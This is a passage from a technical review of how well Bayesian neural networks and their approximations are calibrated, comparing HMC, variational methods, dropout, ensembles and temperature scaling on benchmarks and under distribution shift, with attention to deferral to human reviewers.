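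Most of the computation goes into the second step. Each small step needs the slope of the log posterior over the whole training set, which takes about as much work as one epoch (a full pass through the data) of ordinary training. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which one sample for an image classifier took 70,248 such steps and about an hour on 512 specialized processors. The full run used as much computation as 60 million epochs, compared with 500 epochs for ordinary training of the same network.

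*Stochastic-gradient* samplers estimate the slope from a small batch of training cases and skip the accept-or-reject step. This makes them fast enough for ordinary use, but the batches add noise, and no step corrects the samplers' errors.

### The cold-posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a carefully tuned stochastic-gradient sampler on two networks. One was a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On both tasks, the standard posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.2%, compared with 92.2% for the single network.

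A sharpened posterior did better. The sharpening raises the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Lower values make it "cold", concentrating it on the best-fitting weights. (Temperature scaling is a different operation, applied to a trained network's raw scores.) Predictions on CIFAR-10 improved markedly below about $T = 0.1$, and the text model did best between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and the ECE of both networks.

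Cooling amounts to counting the data several times. In the five-patient example, $T = 0.5$ makes the five patients count as ten, and the estimated risk for the next patient falls from 14% to 1/12, or 8%. At $T = 0.1$ they count as fifty, and the estimate falls to 1/52, or 2%. As $T$ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the raw frequency of 0%.

If the prior and the model are right, no other temperature can beat $T=1$ on average. Wenzel and colleagues therefore looked for a fault in the calculation, the prior or the likelihood. They checked the calculation by generating artificial data from small networks drawn from a known prior, so that $T=1$ had to be best. It was best with both their sampler and HMC, and the two samplers' results agreed closely. The prior seemed more suspect, because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images to the same few classes.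 Changing the prior's variance did not remove the advantage of other temperatures, however, and they left its cause open.

### Three chains on 512 processors

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with HMC itself. They used almost the same two networks and added CIFAR-100. To divide the work evenly among processors, they trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images. They ran three independent chains for each task at $T=1$ and kept a total of 720 samples for CIFAR-10, 120 for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for IMDB.

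On all three tasks, HMC had higher accuracy and a higher log-likelihood (a lower log loss) than every method the team tried that needed less computation. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of 50 separately trained networks, and 83.4% for a single network. These figures are lower than the 92.2% above partly because this team did not add altered copies of the images to the training set.

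Calibration did not improve in the same way. The single network had the worst ECE on every task, but HMC was only about level with the methods that need less computation. A variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, was especially well calibrated on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, HMC was underconfident, and the reliability curves for deep ensembles and the variational method were closer to the diagonal. Underconfidence is the safer error for a deferral system because it wastes reviewers' time on cases the system could have decided itself, rather than letting the system decide cases it will get wrong.

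The choice of prior had little effect on calibration. On IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain, the ECE was 0.029 for a Gaussian prior, 0.025 for a mixture of two Gaussians and 0.024 for a logistic prior, whose tails are heavier. This is good calibration, since confidence differed from accuracy by only two or three percentage points on average. Accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%.

Far more accurate sampling improved the predictions, but the stated confidences were no more reliable than those of 50 ordinary networks. These results suggest that shortcuts in computing the posterior are not the main source of average miscalibration when the test data resemble the training data.

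### Did the chains reach the posterior?

That conclusion depends on HMC having sampled the posterior properly, which nobody can verify directly. The usual check, $\hat{R}$, compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each chain. If the chains have explored the same region, $\hat{R}$ is close to 1. Izmailov and colleagues computed it for every predicted probability on the test sets and found values below 1.1 for about 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. This does not necessarily affect calibration, since very different weights can give the same predictions.

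A low $\hat{R}$ cannot rule out a region that all three chains missed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes network posteriors as many high-density regions separated by low-probability basins that a sampler may not cross in any reasonable time. A forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the 2021 sampler did not cover the posterior properly, for this reason or another. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that with total computation held fixed, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. If one chain had been trapped among networks that all made similar predictions, extra chains should have helped more. The samples probably represent the posterior's predictions well, but "close to exact" is an unproven judgement based on these checks.

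### What caused the cold-posterior effect

HMC predicted well at $T=1$, which contradicts the 2020 result. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the difference on images to *data augmentation*, the practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. They reran the earlier team's own code with augmentation on and off, and with two ways of rescaling the signals inside the network:

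| Rescaling | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ | Log loss at $T=1$ | Log loss at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | On | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalization | On | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalization | Off | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalization | Off | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

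Cooling helped with augmentation on and hurt with it off, under every rescaling tested. One plausible reason is that a flipped photograph gives the network some new information, but the standard formula still counts the picture and all its altered copies as one observation. This undercounting makes the posterior too wide, and cooling compensates by narrowing it. The database that listed every patient twice had the opposite problem, because overcounting made its posterior too narrow.

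The earlier experiments are partly consistent with this. When Wenzel and colleagues switched off augmentation and batch normalization, the best cold posterior reached 87.8% accuracy against 87.1% at $T=1$, with nearly identical log loss (0.393 and 0.392). They called this slightly inconclusive and pointed to their text model, which used no augmentation and still did better when cold. The 2021 team ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy from the text model at $T=1$, up from the 81% reported earlier, so the effect on text may have come from the sampler's settings.

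Augmentation may not be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes it to how people build benchmark data sets. If a picture enters the set only when several labellers agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes. The theory predicts that random label errors should remove the effect, and in the paper's experiments the effect shrank and finally reversed as label noise increased. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) still found it hard to determine the conditions under which the effect occurs.

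Researchers also dispute whether cooling breaks Bayesian rules. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that it does not, partly because a cold posterior could be the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues reply that the altered likelihood $p(y \mid x,\theta)^{1/T}$ no longer sums to one over the classes, and that normalizing it introduces a factor that depends on $\theta$, which changes the posterior. Their algebra seems correct, but a likelihood that undercounts the evidence is still misspecified, and a temperature below 1 can partly repair it.

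Researchers have not quite settled whether colder posteriors improve calibration. On IMDB with HMC, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures tried, but colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

### How overconfident networks can average to a calibrated prediction

The individual networks that HMC samples are often badly overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues show that, for some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability of the correct class is near 1 in one sample and near 0 in another. They suggest that a wide prior on the weights favours networks with extreme outputs, and that the training data do not counteract this because a large network can produce extreme outputs and still classify every training example correctly.

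The networks' average prediction can still be calibrated. Suppose that, for a group of scans, 80 of 100 sampled networks give a 99% chance of a tumour and the other 20 give 1%. The average is $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.01$, or 79.4%. If 79.4% of the scans in this group do show a tumour, the average is perfectly calibrated for the group. A network picked at random from the 100 is 99% confident on every scan but classifies only about 68% of them correctly.

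In this example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.73 bits, of which 0.65 are epistemic by the formula given earlier. Keeping only one network would lose the information about this disagreement. However, the networks may not disagree by the right amount. If they disagree too much, the average prediction is underconfident, as it was on CIFAR-10.

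### Corrupted images

HMC, the most exact method, did worst on corrupted images, even though Bayesian neural networks are supposed to be most useful when new data differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five intensities. Averaged over all kinds and intensities, accuracy was 70.9% for HMC, 71.0% for the single network, 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 78.8% for a simple stochastic-gradient sampler. HMC also had the worst log-likelihood.

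Accuracy does not measure calibration, and log-likelihood mixes calibration with sharpness, so a low value of either does not establish that a classifier is poorly calibrated. A classifier that is right about 44% of badly damaged images is well calibrated if its confidence on them also averages about 44% and varies with its accuracy. A deferral rule with a 90% threshold would then send most of those images to a person. A classifier with 69% accuracy and 95% confidence would be more dangerous. The team measured ECE on the damaged images and described the results as mixed across the kinds of damage. The experiment therefore shows that HMC lost accuracy under distribution shift, but not whether its calibration suffered more than that of other methods.

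In another test, which bears more directly on deferral, the team mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from other data sets and measured how often a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one (50% would be chance). With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, HMC scored 85.7% and the deep ensemble 85.3%. With photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 88.1% and the ensemble 85.3%. A method designed only to detect unfamiliar inputs scored 88.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.1% on the house numbers, so a system that needs to catch unfamiliar inputs probably should not rely on the predictive probability alone.

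### Weights that the training data never constrain

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the loss of accuracy. Its simplest example is MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black (zero). Any weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero, so it affects neither the predictions for the training images nor the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior, and each HMC sample gives it a random value from that prior.

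The random weights do no harm when the corners of an image are zero. If the corners contain noise, the weights multiply nonzero values and the result spreads through the network. Ordinary training and deep ensembles avoid this problem because they penalise large weights, which pushes any weight with no effect on the training predictions towards zero.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation. Suppose a clinic takes each patient's temperature with two thermometers, which agree throughout the training data. A model computes a score from the two standardized readings,

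$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

and gives a probability of illness of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Because $x_1 = x_2$, the data only provide information about the sum of the weights. Say they fix it at 2. If each weight has a normal prior with variance 1, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ has variance 2 before the data arrive and still has variance 2 afterwards, however many patients the clinic sees.

When both thermometers read 1, every sampled model gives a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. If one breaks and the readings become 4 and −2, the score becomes $2 + 3(w_1 - w_2)$, with a standard deviation of 4.2 across the sampled models. About a third of them put the risk below 50%, and the average probability drops to 67%. Ordinary training with a weight penalty would have produced $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, which would still give 88%.

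A drop to 67% is arguably the better response to a broken thermometer, and it might well prompt a deferral. In this model the random contributions are symmetric and leave the average on the same side of 50%. Izmailov and colleagues note that models linear in their parameters usually avoid the problem. In a deep network, the random contributions do not cancel, because a typical unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Random inputs therefore shift the unit's average output as well as making its output more variable, and the class with the highest probability can change.

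The measurements fit this account. In directions where the MNIST training images hardly vary, HMC's weights followed the prior almost exactly, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Adding noise in those directions damaged HMC's predictions but not those from ordinary training. On the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, HMC was over five points more accurate than ordinary training on clean images, but under the most severe pixelation its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for ordinary training. Rotating or shearing the digits, which tends to preserve the linear relations, did much less harm than noise.

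The explanation also suggests a partial fix, which is to use a prior that gives the first layer little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many of the tests, but HMC still lost to ordinary training on images with altered contrast. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference overall. Medical scans often have constant borders and strongly correlated measurements, so a hospital that changes its scanner could plausibly run into this problem, even with an exact posterior.

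### Newer samplers

Since 2021, most work on sampling has focused on reducing the computation it needs. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, start each chain from a network trained in the ordinary way, then run a sampler that keeps the simulated particle's total energy fixed. They leave out the accept-or-reject step because it forces the sampler to take very small steps in networks with many weights. On a data set about protein structure, sampling took 20 minutes, compared with 153 for a self-tuning version of HMC.

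They measured calibration on six regression problems, using networks with two layers of 16 units. The error here is the typical gap between stated and actual interval coverage, for intervals of 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%:

| Data set | Deep ensemble | Self-tuning HMC | Microcanonical ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
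| Energy | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

The new method was clearly better calibrated than the deep ensemble on three data sets and slightly worse on the other three. Both samplers tended to be slightly underconfident. These results are somewhat more favourable to sampling than the 2021 image results, but the networks were tiny, and some of the test sets were too small to measure the coverage of a 95% interval well. The chains failed the usual convergence thresholds, and Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that their starting points bias the samples.

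Their method still needs the whole training set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapt it to small batches. They prove that batch noise distorts the sampled distribution when the noise is stronger in some directions than others, and reduce the distortion by rescaling the weights. On three artificial targets with known answers, this cut the error in eight of nine tests with uneven noise. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, reduce computation with a hybrid method. It starts with a fast approximation, identifies the many weights that contribute little to the uncertainty of the predictions, and uses HMC only for the rest. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, ran samplers for much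 longer than earlier studies and concluded that staying near the starting point is not necessarily a disadvantage.

These studies do not overturn the 2021 findings, since they mostly reduce the computation needed for sampling and do not show that it gives better calibration than a good ensemble on large image tasks. They do show that a careless shortcut can make calibration worse. *HyperMC* (2026) tested six stochastic-gradient samplers on MNIST and warns that badly chosen settings can give poorly calibrated predictions while accuracy stays fairly high, so tuning a sampler for accuracy alone is risky.

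Many methods called Bayesian are also further from the posterior than the name implies. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested four popular approximations, including variational inference and a stochastic-gradient sampler. When data arrived in stages, the methods updated inconsistently and forgot what they had learned from earlier data, neither of which would happen with an exact posterior. Their calibration has to be measured directly, because the guarantees for exact Bayesian inference do not cover them.

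## Cheaper approximations and their measured calibration

Few teams can run the equivalent of 60 million training epochs for one classifier, so most Bayesian neural networks rely on approximations that require one to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Each approximation keeps only part of the posterior, which affects the probabilities that a deferral system would use.

A *mode* of the posterior is a weight setting more probable than its neighbours. A neural network's posterior has many modes, and ordinary training produces a single weight setting near one of them.

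### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way, with weights $\hat\theta$ near a mode. It measures how sharply the log posterior falls away from that mode and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\ H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(\theta \mid D)\,\Big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}$$

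The matrix $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Most users therefore apply the method only to the last layer and simplify the matrix. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* that fitting this version takes a single pass over the training data. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) keeps some of the correlations between last-layer weights for CIFAR-10, but only the diagonal of the matrix for the much larger ImageNet. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from the normal distribution and averages the resulting probabilities.

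The Laplace approximation ignores every mode except the one it describes, and any skew in that one. If one of five patients is ill and the prior is uniform, the exact risk for the next patient is 2/7, or 29%. The Laplace approximation gives 20%, where the posterior peaks, and puts 13% of its probability on risks below zero. Applying it to the log odds removes the impossible values and gives about 31%, so the answer depends on which scale the modeller uses. The last-layer version also treats the weights in all earlier layers as exactly known.

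### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions $q(\theta)$. Training finds that member by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The expectation rewards distributions whose weights fit the data. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalizes distributions that are far from the prior. In the *mean-field* version, every weight has its own independent normal distribution, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The usual algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, draws random weights at each training step and adjusts the means and standard deviations according to how well those weights performed. Prediction works as it does for the Laplace approximation.

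Seligmann and colleagues report that the method took about five times as long to train as an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Restricting it to the last layer reduced this to between 1.6 and 3.7 times as long on larger tasks.

Mean-field inference loses the other modes and all correlations between weights, so it cannot represent two weights that are individually uncertain but have a known sum. In the earlier example of a clinic with two thermometers, the data fixed the sum of two weights at 2 but left their difference with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the data determine the sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the best mean-field fit gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.1, and their difference 0.14, a tenth of the correct value. When one thermometer breaks, the exact posterior lowers the probability of illness from 88% to 67%, but the mean-field version still gives 87%.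 A deferral system that used it would probably miss the fault.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Users normally turn it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same case through the network perhaps 20 times, and averages the probabilities. The method requires no extra computation during training.

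The random switching defines a distribution over networks, but in the usual version the developer sets that distribution's spread by choosing the dropout rate. At a rate of 10%, each unit is dropped in a tenth of the runs, whether the network was trained on five patients or five million. An exact posterior would narrow as the data accumulate. All the sampled networks are also thinned copies of one network, so the method covers at most one mode of the posterior. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, cite evidence that the method's uncertainty estimates tend to be uniform across inputs and fail to rise where training data are missing.

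### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, typically five to ten, trained from different random starts. This multiplies the compute needed for both training and prediction by the number of networks. An ensemble can reach several modes of the posterior, but it reduces each one to a single point and gives every network the same weight, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it.

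Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles, presented them as a competitor to Bayesian methods. Seligmann and colleagues count them as Bayesian, following Wilson and Izmailov's argument that a few points at different modes roughly approximate the posterior. They admit that this basically means hoping the networks end up at different modes. Nothing makes the networks reach each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, so adding more networks need not bring their average closer to the Bayesian answer. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a variant, the anchored ensemble, which uses the prior in training each network so that the ensemble better approximates the posterior.

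The five well patients show how an ensemble can fail. If five programs each search for the single risk that best fits these data, all of them arrive at 0%, wherever they start. Their average is also 0%, and they show no disagreement that would indicate uncertainty, because the programs can disagree only when training can lead to different estimates.

Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 matched those from the HMC samples described earlier. They used total variation, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. A single network scored 0.172 and a deep ensemble 0.144. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG came closer, at 0.132 and 0.130. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that ordinary training passes through in its last epochs.

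By this test, two methods that cover only one mode were more Bayesian than the ensemble. But the ensemble was better calibrated than HMC on the same images, with an ECE of 0.010 compared with 0.069. For deferral, the measured calibration of ensembles therefore matters more than whether they are Bayesian.

### Temperature scaling

The main non-Bayesian rival is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. Xu and colleagues describe it as still the most common correction after training. A network gives each class $c$ a raw score $z_c$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number $T$:

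$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held out from training. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 98%. With $T=2$ it falls to 88%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, the ranking of cases by confidence does not change either.

Fitting $T$ takes almost no compute, but it adds no information about what the network has failed to learn. The same $T$ applies to a familiar scan and to one from an unknown machine, and the held-out cases usually resemble the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore consider correction after training a strong baseline on familiar data but a weaker one under distribution shift.

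### Bayesian networks against correction after training

Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, tested whether a Bayesian network does better than an ordinary one calibrated after training. They used 20 public data sets, ranging from credit approval to breast cancer, and networks with two hidden layers of four units. Unlike mean-field, their variational method allowed some correlations between weights.

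They compared it with three corrections. Platt scaling resembles temperature scaling but adds an offset, isotonic calibration fits a step function that never decreases, and beta calibration fits a more flexible smooth curve. Their main measure was log loss.

The Bayesian network had the best average rank of the five methods, at 2.1. Beta calibration followed at 2.7, the uncorrected network at 2.8, Platt scaling at 3.2 and isotonic calibration at 4.3. Only the difference between the Bayesian network and isotonic calibration was statistically significant. The uncorrected network ranked above Platt scaling and isotonic calibration, which suggests that fitting a correction to a small calibration set can make a network's estimates worse.

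Some of the Bayesian network's largest wins seem to have little to do with calibration. On a set of image segments in seven equally common classes, the ordinary network's log loss was 0.410 with or without correction, the same as from always predicting the base rate of one in seven. Its scores on satellite images and handwritten digits also match those from predicting the base rate. The ordinary network had apparently learned nothing from these three data sets, so correction could not help. On the other 17, the Bayesian network had the lowest log loss seven times, still more often than any rival. These results moderately favour the Bayesian network on small tables of data, but the study did not test temperature scaling.

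A Cambridge master's dissertation, Heek's *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), found that variational and sampling methods gave calibrated networks only when their settings were tuned for calibration instead of accuracy. Heek compared the number of errors that each network's confidence implied with the number it made on the 10,000 MNIST test digits:

| Method | Errors implied by confidence | Errors made |
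|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50% rate | 73 | 44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 35% rate | 50 | 46 |
| Bayes by Backprop, special prior and reduced KL penalty | 140 | 79 |
| Bayes by Backprop, training stopped early | 68 | 67 |

The standard 50% dropout rate produced slightly fewer errors but left the model clearly underconfident. Heek chose 35% because it brought the predicted and actual error counts together, so their agreement partly reflects that choice. The dropout rate here acts much like a temperature. Several of the variational methods also needed the KL penalty reduced to between a third and a hundredth of its proper size, so the posterior approximation did not provide calibration by itself in these experiments.

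### What corrupted images do to each method

The best-known early comparison under distribution shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). In Seligmann and colleagues' summary, it tested a small selection of popular methods and found that deep ensembles performed best and variational inference worst. Seligmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer methods and a measure that shows the direction of the error, the *signed* calibration error:

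$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

The signed calibration error is ECE without the absolute value. It equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence, positive values mean underconfidence, and opposite errors can cancel. For the invented test set of 1,000 cases in the earlier ECE example, it would be −0.041. Seligmann and colleagues found that cancellation was rare because most networks were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions.

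On clean CIFAR-10 images, the single network, last-layer Laplace and Bayes by Backprop were overconfident by 0.040 to 0.046. Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble were almost perfectly calibrated, and SWAG was underconfident by 0.042. Every method moved towards overconfidence as the images became more corrupted. Between the clean images and the heaviest corruption, the shift in signed error was 0.22 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.16 for Laplace and 0.15 for dropout, but only 0.08 for the ensemble and 0.05 for SWAG. SWAG's signed error ended closest to zero, partly because SWAG started out underconfident.

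HMC went from underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.068, to overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.054. Its accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, to 59%, but its average confidence fell by only 19 points. Because it started underconfident, its calibration error was no larger at the end than at the start.

Variational inference is not inherently overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty by 0.2 for Bayes by Backprop, which has an effect like a cold posterior's. They trained a related variational method with the full penalty, and it was underconfident by 0.041 on clean images. This fits Heek's experience that the full penalty tends to add too much noise.

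Averaging several networks, on the other hand, has a predictable effect on confidence. If $p_n(c)$ is the probability that network $n$ gives to class $c$, then

$$\max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(c) \ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_c p_n(c)$$

An ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members. This helps when the members are overconfident, but can cause underconfidence when they are already calibrated or too cautious. For instance, ensembles of SWAG models were underconfident by 0.099 on clean images and by 0.082 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

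The size of these errors varies widely between networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports a similar test with a different CIFAR-10 network. Under the heaviest corruption, the deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.206, compared with 0.075 in Seligmann and colleagues' test, and dropout had an ECE of 0.251, compared with 0.141. The ensemble had the lower ECE in both tests, but a hospital could not use either study to predict how large its own classifier's error would be.

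### Shifts from the real world

Artificial blur only partly reproduces the changes in data that occur in use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used WILDS, a collection of data sets whose test cases differ naturally from the training cases. The table gives signed calibration errors on four of these data sets. For the toxic comments, the error covers only the demographic group on which each method was least accurate.

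| Method | Wildlife photos, new cameras | Satellite images, other years | Product reviews, new reviewers | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.140 | −0.353 | −0.067 | −0.353 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.052 | −0.449 | −0.067 | −0.347 |
| Last-layer mean-field | −0.093 | −0.293 | −0.154 | −0.361 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.138 | −0.349 | −0.019 | −0.417 |
| SWAG | −0.117 | −0.327 | +0.031 | −0.184 |
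| Deep ensemble | −0.015 | −0.128 | −0.058 | −0.349 |

All but one of these 24 results show overconfidence. The satellite figures are averages over all regions, and the calibration errors were larger in the region where the networks were least accurate. There, the single network classified 31% of images correctly with an average confidence of 84%. The deep ensemble was much better calibrated, classifying 34% correctly with an average confidence of 61%, but its confidence was still far too high for a rule that uses it to decide cases automatically.

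The Laplace approximation was the best single-network method on the wildlife photos and the worst on the satellite images, where its accuracy also fell to 37%, compared with 52% for the uncorrected network. Drawing 100 weight samples instead of 10 made no difference on the satellite images, and Seligmann and colleagues think the approximation itself failed.

Ensembles greatly reduced overconfidence on both image tasks but barely reduced it on the two text tasks. For text, the team fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They suspect that all the copies ended at the same mode because they started from the same weights. This would be the same failure as that of the five programs that all arrived at 0%. The explanation is incomplete, because the image networks also started from shared weights, apart from a new last layer, and their ensembles still worked.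 Both text tasks used the same small model, and other language models may behave differently.

The toxic comments also show that a low average calibration error can hide dangerous overconfidence in one group. The single network had an ECE of only 0.012 over all comments, but in the worst group it was right 42% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. SWAG was less overconfident in that group only because its confidence was lower everywhere. Over all comments it was underconfident by 0.152, so a deferral system using SWAG would send people many comments that it could have classified correctly.

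WILDS also includes a regression task in which models estimate the wealth of African communities from satellite images. Every method's intervals were too narrow, even for countries seen in training. In new countries, the average gap between stated and actual interval coverage was 0.38 for a single network, 0.28 for an ensemble and 0.21 for the best variational method.

### Low-rank variational networks

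Newer variational methods try to reduce the number of parameters and restore some of the lost correlations. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) writes each $m \times n$ weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $n \times r$, and applies mean-field inference to the entries of $A$ and $B$. A $128 \times 128$ matrix with $r=15$ then needs distributions for 3,840 entries instead of 16,384. Weights that share an entry of $A$ or $B$ vary together, so the method keeps some correlations, but it gives zero probability to any matrix of rank greater than $r$.

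They tested the low-rank network on records from 44,896 intensive-care stays, predicting which patients would die. The log loss was 0.433 for the low-rank network, 0.401 for ordinary mean-field inference, 0.300 for a deep ensemble and 0.284 for a single ordinary network. About 8.4% of the patients died, and predicting that same risk for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.288.

The low-rank network therefore had a worse log loss than the constant forecaster, even though it ranked patients well. In 89.5% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died. The refinement part of its log loss cannot exceed 0.288, so at least 0.145 of the total is miscalibration. Recalibration after training could probably remove much of that, since the ranking is good. Without it, a deferral threshold on these probabilities would not correspond to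 the actual risk of death.

The low-rank network did better at recognizing unfamiliar patients. It assigned higher epistemic uncertainty to a newborn's record than to an adult's record 80% of the time, compared with 77% for mean-field inference and 74% for the ensemble.

On hourly air-pollution forecasts for Beijing, the low-rank network's intervals contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 31% for the ensemble's. SWAG's intervals contained it 97% of the time but were much wider. On film reviews, the ensemble again had the better log loss, 0.434 compared with 0.527, but took 65 minutes to train instead of 8. Low-rank networks need much less computation than ensembles, but whether they are better calibrated depends on the task.

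### Chest X-rays

Xu and colleagues trained a variational network to classify X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no finding. They measured how often the network was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The plain variational network was 95% accurate, but only 43% of cases fell into one of these two groups. In the other 57%, it was either right but uncertain or wrong but certain. Since it was wrong in only 5% of cases, it must have been right but uncertain in at least 52%. A rule that deferred every uncertain case would therefore send more than half of all X-rays to doctors even though the network had classified them correctly.

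Monte Carlo dropout had 93% accuracy and a 63% share, so by the same reasoning it would needlessly defer at least 30% of cases. Adding a training penalty for confident wrong answers and uncertain right answers raised the share to 90% and accuracy to 97%.

Temperature scaling then reduced that network's ECE from 0.56% to 0.39%. A more elaborate two-temperature scheme, which Xu and colleagues designed to match confidence to uncertainty, increased it to 1.00%. These errors are all small, but the test was easy. Each class came from different public archives, so the network may partly have learned to recognize the archive, and Xu and colleagues do not present the results as evidence of diagnostic skill. The comparison also used only one random seed.

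In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (King's College London), Huang (2026) also adds a calibration penalty to Bayesian training. Huang describes Bayesian learning as a best-effort method whose reliability is only empirical.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

Large language models have billions of weights, so even doubling their number is expensive. Developers who adapt a model to a new task often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices:

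$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

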